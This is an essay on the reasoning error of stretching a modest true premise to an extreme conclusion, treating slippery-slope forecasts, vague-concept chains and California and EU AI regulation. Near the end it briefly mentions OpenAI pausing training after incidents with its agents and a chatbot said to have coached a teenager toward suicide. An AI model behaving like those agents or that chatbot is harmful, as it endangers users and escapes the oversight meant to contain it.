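# Extrapolating from a Small True Premise to an Extreme Conclusion

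## What the error is, and what it is not

Extrapolating from a small true premise to an extreme conclusion is a reasoning error in which someone starts from a modest fact, applies it far beyond the circumstances that made it true, and reaches a drastic claim without justifying the extension. Extrapolation in general means applying a pattern found in one range of cases to cases outside that range, and people could hardly plan anything without it. The error is one way of extrapolating badly. In disputes about technology, it can lead to alarm ("one program misbehaved, so all of them will turn on us") as easily as to reassurance ("the last scare about machines came to nothing, so no machine will ever do serious harm").

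### The four parts

The error has four parts. The starting premise is a modest, true claim, and the endpoint is the extreme conclusion drawn from it. A bridging assumption, often unstated, connects the two. Fourth, the arguer leaves out one or more counterforces, meaning anything that weakens, halts or reverses the movement towards the endpoint, such as a physical limit, a backlash or a correction.

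A day of steady rain raises a river by 10 cm, and somebody concludes that a month of such rain will raise it by 3 m. The premise is a measurement that nobody need dispute, and the arithmetic is right. The error is in the bridging assumption that every further day adds another 10 cm, however high the river already is. The missing counterforce is the outflow, which grows as the river rises because a higher river runs faster and fills a wider channel.

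Suppose each day's rain raises the river 10 cm, and each night the river loses a fifth of its height above normal. After two days it stands 18 cm above normal (8 cm left over from the first day, plus 10), and after three days 24.4 cm. At 50 cm the nightly loss equals the daily gain and the river stops rising. In general, if the river loses a fraction *k* of its extra height each night, its level after *n* days of rain is (10/*k*) × (1 − (1 − *k*)^*n*) cm above normal, with a ceiling of 10/*k* cm.

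| Days of rain | No extra outflow | A fifth lost each night | A hundredth lost each night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 5 | 50 cm | 34 cm | 49 cm |
| 10 | 100 cm | 45 cm | 96 cm |
| 30 | 300 cm | 50 cm | 260 cm |

The forecast of 3 m is six times too high if the outflow is strong, but nearly right if the outflow is weak and the river reaches 2.6 m. Behind a closed dam there is no outflow, so the bridging assumption holds until the water reaches the crest, and 3 m is correct. A critic therefore has to show that a counterforce is strong enough, and acts early enough, to matter. The belief that some counterforce will always act in time is also a bridging assumption, and needs evidence like any other.

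The table also suggests why the error persuades. After one day all three rivers stand at 10 cm, and no measurement taken that day could tell them apart. The philosopher of science Norton (2011), in *Approximation and Idealization*, works through a physical case with the same mathematical shape, a body falling through a weakly resisting medium. Its speed obeys d*v*/d*t* = *g* − *kv*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *k* a friction coefficient. Starting from rest, it reaches the speed

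*v*(*t*) = (*g*/*k*)(1 − e^(−*kt*)) = *gt* − *gkt*²/2 + *gk*²*t*³/6 − …

The first term, *gt*, is the straight-line forecast, in which speed keeps growing in proportion to time. It is almost exact early in the fall. The first correction is a fraction *kt*/2 of that term, so it is negligible at the start and grows as the fall continues. The speed eventually levels off at *g*/*k*. Someone who extended the straight line from accurate measurements of the first moments would badly overestimate the later speed.

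### Some terms from logic and probability

A deductive argument is valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Validity does not require true premises. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of a valid argument with false premises: all toasters are golden, and everything golden can travel through time, so all toasters can travel through time. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion must be true.

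As ordinarily stated, the river argument is invalid, since nothing in it rules out a smaller rise on later days. The usual way to fix such a gap, which Open Education Alberta's *Validity and Soundness* recommends to students, is to supply the missing premise. Writing that premise down is much of the work of criticizing the argument. Adding "every day of rain raises the river by 10 cm, whatever its level" makes the argument valid but visibly unsound, because the added premise is false.

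The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* uses a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is. A formal fallacy is visible in an argument's logical form, whereas an informal fallacy depends on content, so detecting it takes some knowledge of the subject. For example, nobody can tell from the grammar of a sentence that high rivers drain faster. Because content matters, even a valid argument can be fallacious if its premises lack justification, as Rodrigues notes in *Informal Fallacies*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* reports a widely accepted definition under which an argument is fallacious if it is deductively invalid, is very weak inductively, contains an unjustified premise, or ignores available evidence that the arguer should have known about. The leap from a small premise to an extreme conclusion typically fails on the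 last two grounds, because it relies on an unjustified assumption to connect the two and ignores counterforces.

The conditional probability of B given A, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), is the share of cases with A that also have B. Suppose that a month of unbroken rain has a one-in-twenty chance, and that a flood has an even chance if such a month occurs. The chance of both is then one in forty. A speaker who argues at length for the even chance, and leaves listeners believing that a flood is as likely as not, has left out the condition that the month of rain must occur. The probability of an outcome that needs several steps is the product of the probabilities of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, three steps at 80% each leave about a 50% chance of reaching the end.

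### The names it goes by

No single textbook name covers the whole pattern. The nearest is "appeal to extremes". *Appeal to Extremes*, an entry on the website Logically Fallacious, gives an example in which someone objects that Girl Scouts cannot have sold all those cases of cookies in an hour, because that would mean earning $500 an hour, or over a million dollars a year, more than most lawyers make. The bridging assumption is that one hour's takings continue through a working year and go to one person, but a whole troop did the selling and then stopped. The entry's compiler could find no academic source for the name. An open textbook from Affordable Learning Georgia also lists "appealing to extremes", and describes it as pushing an assertion further than the person who made it might ever take it.

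Both accounts deal with what people do to an opponent's claim. That half of the pattern overlaps with the straw man fallacy, which is distorting a view to make it easier to refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one person who holds that industrialisation causes global warming, and an opponent who refutes the claim that industrialisation causes all of mankind's ills.

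People also inflate their own claims, and several of the 231 fallacies listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cover part of this pattern. "Exaggeration" is overstating a step in the argument. In the encyclopedia's example, a girl once yelled at another pupil in the fourth grade and kept quiet when the teacher asked who did it. The yelling is described as "verbal assault" and the silence as "lying", to argue that a club must not elect a known liar prone to assault as its secretary. "Suppressed evidence" covers leaving out counteracting forces. "Stereotyping" covers moving from something partly true about a group's average to a claim about every member. "Slippery slope", which a textbook from Athabasca University Press also calls the wedge argument, covers arguments against a first step because it will lead to, or commits us to, an unacceptable last one.

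### Three neighbours

Hasty generalisation means drawing a conclusion about many cases from a few. A traveller has met two people in Nicaragua, both of them nice, and expects everyone else there to be nice too. The conclusion covers more people, but it doesn't assume they are any nicer than the first two. In the river argument, the quantity itself grows, from 10 cm to 3 m. Meeting another thousand Nicaraguans would either support the traveller's conclusion or refute it, but we would learn little about the thirtieth wet day by measuring the effect of one wet day on a low river another thousand times.

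Worst-case analysis covers what could happen and how much damage it would do, without predicting that it will happen. An engineer who builds a flood bank for a 3 m rise need not believe that this month's rain will bring one. The bank is justified if such a rise is possible and a flooded town would cost far more than a higher bank. Someone who reports the engineer's figure as the expected level commits the error. Critics make the reverse mistake when they mock the engineer for predicting a flood that never came. Worst-case analysis still has to take some account of counterforces, because a rise that the river's outflow makes physically impossible is not a worst case.

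Mathematicians and physicists routinely take quantities to extremes, and they are often right to. *Idealisation*, a chapter of online notes from the London School of Economics, discusses Newton's first law early on. The law describes bodies on which no force acts, although forces nearly always act on the bodies around us. Taking a quantity to an extreme is justified by checking that the property in question stabilises as the quantity grows, and that the limiting case has that property.

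Norton uses three shapes to show how the checks can come out. When a sphere of radius 1 is stretched into an ever longer capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2. An endless cylinder of the same radius also has a ratio of 2, so it can stand in for a very long capsule. If the sphere is instead enlarged evenly, its ratio is 3/*r*, where *r* is the radius, and falls towards zero. But no infinitely large sphere exists to have a ratio of zero, because every point in space lies at a finite distance from the centre. If the sphere is stretched into an ever longer ellipsoid, its ratio approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, but the endless cylinder that the shape turns into has a ratio of 2. Using the cylinder to calculate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would therefore give the wrong answer. The mathematician avoids the error by working out whether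 the bridging assumption holds, which the river forecaster never did.

### Extreme conclusions that are true

Small, steady causes do produce enormous effects. The floor of the Atlantic spreads by something like 2.5 cm a year, which comes to 4,500 km, the width of an ocean, over 180 million years. That conclusion would have sounded wild in 1900, but it stands because geologists have evidence that the spreading continued. Magnetic stripes in the rock on either side of the mid-ocean ridge record the spreading over most of that time and show that its rate varied but it didn't stop. This argument looks far worse than the one about the river if we judge them only by the distance between premise and conclusion.

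An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The river may still rise 3 m, for example, because a dam bursts upstream.

Teachers of critical thinking sometimes overcorrect for this error. Palomar College's teaching page *Slippery Slope* reasonably observes that people do grow used to things they once found unacceptable, but that such movement is rarely in one direction only. It then concludes that movement to an unacceptable extreme is "never inevitable". Going from "rarely" to "never" is itself a leap from a modest truth to an unlimited, if comforting, conclusion. Jarrette and Daly's *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a chapter of an open textbook, sets a better standard by calling a chain of consequences fallacious only when it jumps from a minor premise to a major conclusion without enough evidence or reasoning.

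### Five questions

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that naming a fallacy is no substitute for examining the passage in detail, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the accusation. Five questions help the accuser meet that burden, and they are equally useful to someone defending the argument.

1. **Is the premise true, and over what range?** If a drug's effect rises in a straight line between 10 and 100 milligrams, that is a fact about doses between 10 and 100 milligrams. The applied mathematician Cook, in *Following an idea to its logical conclusion*, remarks that it would be no surprise to see the line bend before 200, and that nobody sane would expect it to hold up to a kilogram.

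2. **What is the bridging assumption?** It should be a full sentence, general enough to reach the endpoint. Cook doubles the length of a football field fifteen times, expecting the area to double each time. The field is by then some 3,000 km long, and the sentence nobody had spoken, "the ground is flat", is no longer close enough to true.

3. **What evidence supports it outside that range?** More observations from inside the range do not count. Evidence from further out does, as with the stripes on the sea floor, and so does an understanding of the mechanism good enough to show that it keeps working.

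4. **Which counterforces does the argument leave out?** Their strength and timing matter as well as their existence. An honest search will also turn up forces that push the other way: once the ground is soaked, more of each day's rain runs straight into the river, and the later days may add more than 10 cm.

5. **Would the same reasoning prove something known to be false?** Many rivers lie in places with 200 wet days a year. At 10 cm a day, with no allowance for outflow, such a river would rise 20 m in a year and 2 km in a century. No river does this, so the reasoning fails as it stands. The arguer may still rescue the forecast by pointing to something that sets the present case apart, such as a closed dam.

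## Slippery slopes: predicting that a first step leads to the last

In politics, whether a small beginning leads to a drastic end usually depends on later decisions. When one law passes, somebody may predict that a worse one will follow. For example, a gun owner who doesn't object to registering his rifle may still oppose a gun register because he expects it to end in confiscation. He starts from a modest fact about a register, concludes that officers will collect the guns, and assumes that the first makes the second likely.

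The causal form of the slippery slope argument is a forecast about what people will do. Some arguers claim instead that nobody can draw a sharp line between the two steps, but that argument depends on vagueness and needs its own tests. The law professor Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision A, which you might find appealing, materially raises the probability that others will bring about a decision B, which you oppose. On this definition, A need not make B certain, or even probable. Many bad slippery slope arguments fail because someone with fair evidence that A makes B somewhat more likely claims that B will happen.

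### What the forecast has to establish

In the survey article *Slippery Slope Arguments*, the philosopher Jefferson holds that anyone assessing such a forecast must check how probable the last step is once the first has happened, and whether the last step is as bad as the arguer assumes. The arguer may not use the badness of the first step as a premise, because the argument is supposed to draw all its force from the last.

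How likely a first step is to lead to the last depends on the pressures in a particular society. When some American cities banned trans fats in restaurants, one critic warned, "Today trans fats, tomorrow hot dogs". The warning is more plausible if campaigners are already lobbying for bans on other unhealthy foods. Another country's experience doesn't show whether ours will ban hot dogs, unless the two countries are alike in the relevant respects. This is true whether that country stopped at trans fats or went on to ban hot dogs.

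Anyone who makes a slippery slope argument also has to explain why A would lead to B when we can already see that A is acceptable and B is not. One explanation is that people come to treat each new restriction as normal and then hardly notice the next. The other is that the people who make the later decision may never have shared our view of B. Jefferson finds the second worry more common in arguments about law. It is also easier to support with evidence, since one can often find out who wants B and how close they are to getting it.

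It can be hard to settle whether B is bad. Jefferson reports an objection from the philosopher Douglas, who argues that if later generations will come to accept B, their acceptance is some evidence that B is acceptable. So the more confidently we predict that they will accept B, the less sure we should be that the change is for the worse. For example, many people would once have been appalled to learn that the abolition of slavery would lead to interracial marriage. But the objection doesn't apply when B comes about because opponents with different values win a vote, since nobody's values have changed.

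### Weighing the slope against the step

Volokh breaks the practical decision into three questions: how much do I like A, how much do I dislike B, and how likely is A to lead others to support B? They fit together in a simple rule. Let *b* be the benefit of A, *h* the harm of B, *p*₁ the probability of B if A goes ahead, and *p*₀ the probability of B if it doesn't. The slope then counts against A by (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h*, and A is worth supporting when

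*b* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h*.

Suppose a town is considering street cameras (A), and a resident worries that the police will later add face recognition and a permanent archive (B). She puts the benefit of the cameras at 10 and the harm of the archive at 100, and assumes the cameras cut crime equally well with or without it.

| Chance of B without A | Chance of B with A | Change | Harm charged to A | Net value of A |
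|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | +7 points | 7 | +3 |
| 5% | 25% | +20 points | 20 | −10 |
| 60% | 65% | +5 points | 5 | +5 |
| 30% | 20% | −10 points | −10 | +20 |

For her, the cameras' benefit equals their expected harm when they raise the chance of the archive by 10 percentage points. In the second row, she should vote against them even though the archive is unlikely. A slope argument can therefore be good without showing that B is likely, provided B is bad enough.

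In the third row, the cameras raise the chance of the archive by only 5 points, from 60% to 65%. Someone who hears only the 65% may count all 65 points against the cameras and reject them. Arguers who give the probability of B after A, but not the probability of B without A, leave out a number needed for the decision. In the last row, the cameras make the archive less likely, perhaps because they satisfy the public's wish for something to be done, so the risk of an archive becomes a reason to support them.

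Refusing A can also have bad consequences, which should be weighed against those of accepting it. Volokh gives the example of a town that sets up a police force. The town may later arm the police, some officers may then shoot innocent people, and in some countries this sequence has ended in a police state. People still accept police forces because living without them is also risky.

Fear of a slippery slope can also block a good idea. Volokh describes a "slippery slope inefficiency", in which a majority likes A on its merits but A fails because enough of its supporters fear B. His remedy is to make B harder to reach. For example, a constitutional right to own guns would let moderate voters support a gun register without worrying about confiscation. If a similar barrier cut the rise in the archive's chances from 20 points to 7, the resident would move from the second row of the table to the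 first and could vote for the cameras.

### How one decision makes another likelier

A first step can lead to the last in several ways, and Volokh lists six for the move from gun registration to confiscation alone. Registration might persuade people that owning a gun is a privilege, seem too small a change to fight over, give gun-control campaigners momentum, or discourage ownership until gun owners no longer have the votes to protect themselves. It might also let the government know whose houses to search, or give the police the legal grounds for a search. He finds only the last two fairly plausible. Both are cases of **lowered cost**, in which A makes B easier to carry out. Without a register, confiscation would mean searching every home, which would be very expensive and would breach the constitutional ban on general searches. Registration came before confiscation in England, New York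 City and Australia, though Volokh grants that nobody can be sure it helped to cause it.

He illustrates the mechanism with an imaginary vote on the street cameras. In principle, 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras whose tapes the police soon wipe, and 60% want the full system with face recognition and an archive. However, 30% of each of the last two groups think installing cameras costs too much. A proposal for the full system at the outset would therefore win only 42% of the vote. A proposal for the modest cameras wins 56%, because the 14% who want only those cameras join the 42%. A few years later the town has already paid for the cameras, so nobody objects to the cost, and the full system passes with 60%. Although no voter has changed his mind about surveillance, the 14% who wanted only the modest cameras helped bring about the outcome they most disliked.

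The slide depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose that changing the law takes 55% of the vote, and that 54% want the full system in principle while 26% want only the modest cameras. The cameras still pass with 56%, but the archive fails with 54%. A six-point shift in opinion is enough to stop the town at the cameras, as the moderates want.

The cameras are a special case of a wider mechanism, **multi-peaked preferences**, in which some people prefer either extreme to the middle. Without such people, those who oppose any change would prefer a small change to a large one, and those who want a large change would prefer a small one to none. Moderates could then safely join the radicals to bring in A and join the traditionalists to stop B. Volokh imagines a country where marijuana is legal and some voters think a ban would be a mistake but an unenforced ban would be worse, because it teaches contempt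 for the law.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Legal | Mild ban | Strict ban |
| 20% | Legal | Strict ban | Mild ban |
| 20% | Mild ban | Legal | Strict ban |
| 10% | Mild ban | Strict ban | Legal |
| 10% | Strict ban | Legal | Mild ban |
| 30% | Strict ban | Mild ban | Legal |

If a change again needs 55%, a strict ban cannot replace legality directly, because only 50% prefer it. A mild ban gets 60% and passes. Once it is law, a proposal to enforce it strictly also gets 60%, including the 20% who wanted marijuana legal all along but prefer a strict ban to a mild one. Going back to legality would get only 50%, so the strict ban stays. Volokh advises moderates to ask, before voting for the mild ban, what fraction of their allies against the strict ban would switch sides once the mild one passed. A pollster could put that question to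 voters, which isn't possible for most slippery slope warnings.

A first step can also lead to later ones through **changed attitudes**, which play no part in either example above. Volokh doesn't think people need to be foolish for this to happen. Someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote may reason that Congress consulted experts before banning it, that Congress gets such things right perhaps 70% of the time, and that peyote is therefore probably dangerous. By the same reasoning, a new law can lead people to accept the principle behind it, and then other laws that rest on that principle. Volokh offers conjectures rather than proof for this effect, and he expects it to be strongest where few people hold firm views, the question looks complicated, and the public trusts the institution that decided it.

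In a later article, *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* (2005), Volokh cites surveys in which American support for abortion rights rose by 6 points between 1972 and 1973, the year the Supreme Court recognised a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*. Support had been rising by about 3 points a year before that. It then stayed roughly level for a few years and, with some fluctuation, fell by a few points over the following decades. If the ruling did shift opinion, that shift did not lead to continued growth in support. Volokh concludes from these figures that opponents who mobilise effectively can limit this kind of slippery slope.

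Court rulings sometimes show more clearly how one step led to another. In 1989 a *Boston Globe* editorial said that a proposed ban on discrimination against gay people would not put Massachusetts on a slippery slope towards gay marriage. In 2003 the state's highest court held that same-sex couples had a right to marry, relying partly on the legislature's decision to ban such discrimination. Many readers will welcome that outcome, but a forecast can be accurate even if the forecaster is wrong about whether the outcome is bad.

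Such forecasts also fail. In 1872 the Supreme Court of Tennessee refused to recognise an interracial marriage from another state, warning that it would otherwise have to accept fathers married to daughters, and harems at the doors of the capitol. American courts later accepted interracial marriage and had no difficulty distinguishing it from polygamy. Volokh adds that even when later laws do follow earlier ones, both may have a common cause, such as a change in public feeling.

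### Slopes made of arguments

*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by the economists Rizzo and Whitman (2003), starts from the fact that legislators and judges have to justify what they do. It treats a slippery slope as primarily a slope of arguments, in which accepting one justification makes people readier to accept another. To predict a slide, one has to know which arguments supporters of B will use, and why those arguments will persuade more people once A is in place.

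Their main example is public healthcare. If taxpayers cover everyone's medical bills, people may take more risks with their health, and costs will rise. "Your diet is costing me money" then becomes a better argument than when people paid for themselves, and voters who used to dislike rules about diet may start to favour them. The forecast depends on whether voters see other people's habits as a cost to themselves and believe it right to restrict those habits to save money, which can be checked against evidence.

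A slide can also happen when people accept, one at a time, two proposals that hardly anyone would accept together. Rizzo and Whitman imagine that 51% of voters prefer generous welfare to the status quo. Once welfare is generous, a different 51% want to restrict immigration so that newcomers cannot claim it. Both measures pass, even though 98% of voters preferred the original situation to the combination, because only 2% of voters belonged to both majorities.

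Critics often reply that if B is a bad idea, we can simply decline to do it. The economists Whitman and Rizzo (2007), in *Paternalist Slopes*, object that "we" is ambiguous, because the people who decide about B may be different people with different views. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A reasonable distinction is one that somebody can defend with a sensible argument, while an effective distinction is one that people will hold to. Only effective distinctions stop a slide, and some of them are arbitrary. The objection is a good one, but it shows only that later decision-makers might ignore the line between A and B. Anyone who predicts the slide still has to give some reason to think that they will.

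Rizzo and Whitman also distinguish the slippery slope argument from the slippery slope event, because a convincing warning may prevent the slide it describes. If voters reject A because they fear it will lead to B, nobody learns whether B would have followed. This makes it hard to measure how often such warnings are right, and the fair test cases are those in which A went ahead anyway.

### When a first victory blocks the next

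Even after A has happened, it may make B less likely. The Massachusetts court used earlier gay-rights laws as a reason to go further, and the California Supreme Court did something similar in 2008. About a year before the California ruling, Maryland's highest court considered the same kind of laws but upheld the state's ban on same-sex marriage. It reasoned that gay people had won so many political victories that they were not powerless enough to need special protection from the courts. The lawyer Schraub (2013) uses this contrast in *Sticky Slopes* to introduce the idea of a sticky slope, where winning A makes it harder to win B.

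He describes several ways this can happen. A victory may rouse opponents who had been inactive. Legal doctrine may make a group's protection depend on its weakness, as in Maryland. Lawyers may win an early case with a cautious argument that later rules out the larger claim. Or the public may feel that it has done enough. Some environmental groups opposed an American climate bill in 2009 for that reason, fearing that people would mistake a weak law for a solution and stop pressing for a strong one.

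The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Momentum Slippery Slopes* gives the example of the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure. When the House of Representatives passed it in 1991, its supporters declared that the gun lobby had lost its aura of invincibility and looked forward to more victories. But a win can also enrage the other side, and a forecaster who counts only the encouragement it gives supporters ignores that effect. Under the earlier rule, this means *p*₁ may be smaller than *p*₀.

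Schraub cautions that judges may cite earlier victories as a respectable reason for a decision they would have reached anyway, in which case the victories didn't cause the defeat. The caution also applies to courts, including the one in Massachusetts, that cite earlier laws as a reason to go further.

### "You oppose the first step anyway"

People who warn that A will lead to B very often dislike A itself. Listeners may suspect that the talk of consequences is a cover, and that the speaker would oppose A even if B were impossible. Volokh accepts that these speakers often dislike A but denies that it matters. A slope argument is addressed to people who disagree with the speaker about A but agree about B. Repeating that A is wrong is pointless with this audience, so the speaker may properly argue that A will lead to B, which both sides reject. The argument is honest as long as the speaker believes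 the prediction.

Some people have no strong view on the first step but oppose the last. In one American poll in 2004, 46% of respondents had no strong view either way on same-sex marriage, and in another in 2005, 92% called polygamy morally wrong. A person in both groups might well change sides on same-sex marriage if told that it would lead to polygamy.

Jefferson is less easily satisfied. The most convincing slope forecasts tend to be those in which A and B look alike. But a speaker who thinks B is wrong and sees A as similar probably thinks A is wrong for the same reasons, and should say so and defend that view as well. Relying on perceived similarity can also make the forecast inaccurate. Opponents of same-sex marriage who predicted marriage between humans and animals may have sincerely thought the two similar, but they failed to grasp distinctions that other people find obvious.

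Volokh and Jefferson both seem to me to be right, Volokh about the logic and Jefferson about the danger. A speaker's dislike of A does not make the forecast that A will lead to B false. But it does make the speaker a poor judge of how many other people will fail to tell A from B, so an estimate of that number should rest on other evidence.

### Two forecasts about AI rules

People make opposite slippery slope predictions about AI regulation. Some fear that modest regulation will grow into total control of the technology, while others fear that relaxing a single rule will end all restraint.

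The first fear dates back at least to the 1780s, when James Madison, opposing a tax to support Christian ministers, wrote that "it is proper to take alarm at the first experiment on our liberties". In the AI debate, Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the American government's power to sanction AI companies "faces few clear limits". Volokh proposed preventing a slide by putting a firm barrier in front of B, and Londoño complains that such a barrier is missing. Its absence makes B easier to reach, but does not show that anyone is trying to get there.

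Slippery-slope predictions about AI regulation can be tested against California's record. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI models. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after objections from the technology industry. In September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

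SB 53 left out the independent audits that SB 1047 had contained. In February 2026 Wiener, who supported this next step, predicted that the audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). His prediction was too cautious, because Newsom himself signed two bills on audits that September. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and standards for their independence, as reported in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

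The rules on chatbots also grew. In 2025 Newsom signed a law requiring platforms to remind users that they are talking to a machine, and within hours vetoed a much stricter bill to protect children. A year later he signed a package that requires chatbot operators to conduct risk assessments, according to the Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026). The package also requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026).

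Anyone who predicted in 2025 that stricter laws would soon follow California's modest ones was right. It is much less clear whether the modest laws caused the stricter ones. The legislature had already passed a bill with audits in 2024, so audits had a fair chance of becoming law with or without SB 53. The Associated Press reports that one of the chatbot laws was inspired by the story of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide and whose mother said a chatbot had coached him. SB 53 may have made audits easier to carry out, since auditors can check companies against the safety plans they now have to publish. In that case it would be responsible for some of the rise in the chance of audits, but probably not most of it.

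The California laws described here fall short of total control. They require disclosure, audits and safeguards, but none requires developers to get the state's permission to train a model. One outright ban, on selling toys with chatbots in them for children under 16, lasts four years. The National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed three of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him in 2026, and that one he signed removed some private rights to sue over online tracking. In the same weeks, the heads of the largest AI companies were in Washington to endorse self-regulation with President Trump, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Anyone who predicts total control has to explain why vetoes, time limits and a hostile federal government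 will not prevent it.

In Europe the movement has partly reversed. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is far broader than anything in California. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amending law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Neither forecast would lead one to expect a single law to loosen some rules and tighten others.

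AI companies have provided the clearest test of the fear that relaxing one restraint ends all restraint. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". The headline was accurate if it referred to the pledge, but as a forecast that companies would stop pausing, it proved wrong within six months. In August Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks that summer, and in September announced a wider pause after further incidents with its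 agents, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

These pauses refute the unlimited version of the forecast, but a more modest version could still be true. With a pledge, outsiders know in advance when a company will stop, whereas in 2026 the companies chose when to pause and for how long, after things had already gone wrong. The pauses also do not show what either company would do if pausing meant losing its place to a rival, the situation that Anthropic's new policy addresses.

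*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column published on 2 December, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since called for strict outside limits, all on the same day. The appeal is not binding, but it is the kind of pressure Jefferson tells forecasters to look for, and it makes further regulation more likely than it was in the summer. The next fixed date for those who fear looser regulation is December 2027, when the first of Europe's postponed duties takes effect. A second postponement would be better evidence of a slide than the first was.

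## Stretching a concept by small steps

We can check a forecast about gun registers or street cameras against what people later do, but some slippery slope arguments involve no forecast. They start with a case that plainly falls under a word such as "safe" or "sentient", move through a series of nearly identical cases, and conclude that the word also covers something at the far end of the series. Every step is part of the reasoning, so the argument can go wrong whatever people later do.

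### The heap and the speed limit

Behind these arguments lies an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so it seems that we could take away grain after grain and still have a heap when only one was left. The same reasoning works with speeds. Everyone agrees that 20 mph is safe on a certain residential street and that 70 mph is not. But somebody argues:

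1. 20 mph is safe.
2. If a speed is safe, so is a speed half a mile an hour faster.
3. Therefore (after a hundred uses of line 2) 70 mph is safe.

Line 2 is the tolerance premise, the bridging assumption that if a word applies to one case, it also applies to the next. The argument is valid, line 1 is true, and line 3 is false, so the tolerance premise must be false, although nobody can point to the half mile an hour at which it fails.

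The tolerance premise is also suspect because it works just as well backwards. If 70 mph is unsafe, and half a mile an hour less never makes an unsafe speed safe, then 20 mph is unsafe too. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, give an example from the abortion debate: a foetus is sentient at birth, and one second cannot make the difference between sentience and its absence, so a foetus is sentient at conception. An opponent could start from a fertilised egg that feels nothing, add one second at a time, and conclude that a baby at birth feels nothing either, so the premise cannot settle the dispute.

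A blurred boundary therefore doesn't make the two ends alike. Jefferson writes in the survey of slippery slope arguments that we can infer at most that decisions about some cases in the middle will be somewhat arbitrary. Speed limits are the standard example. A limit of 28 or 32 mph might save as many lives as one of 30, and no one can show that 30 is the correct figure. The town still needs a limit, and any figure close to 30 will do, but 70 will not. The council can't justify choosing 30 over 31, but that isn't a reason to allow 70.

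### A hundred small doubts

Suppose the street becomes unsafe somewhere between 20 and 70 mph, and we have no idea which of the hundred half-mph steps crosses the line. Each step then has a 1% chance of crossing it, so each use of the tolerance premise ("if 43 mph is safe, so is 43.5") is 99% likely to be true. A careful person could accept any one of them. But one of the steps must cross the line, so the chance that all hundred uses of the premise are true is zero.

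A valid argument's conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is, and the chance of that is no greater than the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false. If the premises have uncertainties *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ, then

P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ).

With a hundred premises, each uncertain by 0.01, the right-hand side is 1 − 1 = 0. So even though every premise is nearly certain, the conclusion is not guaranteed a probability above zero.

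| Steps taken | Speed reached | Probability that it is safe | Probability if the doubts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 mph | 90% | 90% |
| 25 | 32.5 mph | 75% | 78% |
| 50 | 45 mph | 50% | 61% |
| 100 | 70 mph | 0% | 37% |

The last column shows the chance that every step holds when each has an independent 1% risk of failing. Some of those failures would coincide, so the chance of having none is higher than if they never overlapped. On the street, only one step can cross the line, so the doubts about each step don't overlap and the total doubt is their sum.

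Reasoning by small steps works well over a few steps. Anyone sure of 20 mph can be 98% sure of 21. The mistake is to treat "99% likely" as "true" a hundred times in a row, ignoring the remaining 1% each time.

### When there really is no difference

The "no principled distinction" argument looks similar but doesn't need a chain of cases. Someone using it claims that A and B are alike in every way that matters, so anyone who allows A must also allow B. Jefferson reports that Keown uses this kind of argument against voluntary euthanasia. Keown argues that a doctor who agrees to end a patient's life at the patient's request must already judge that the patient would be better off dead. If that judgement justifies the killing, it also justifies killing patients who can't express a wish.

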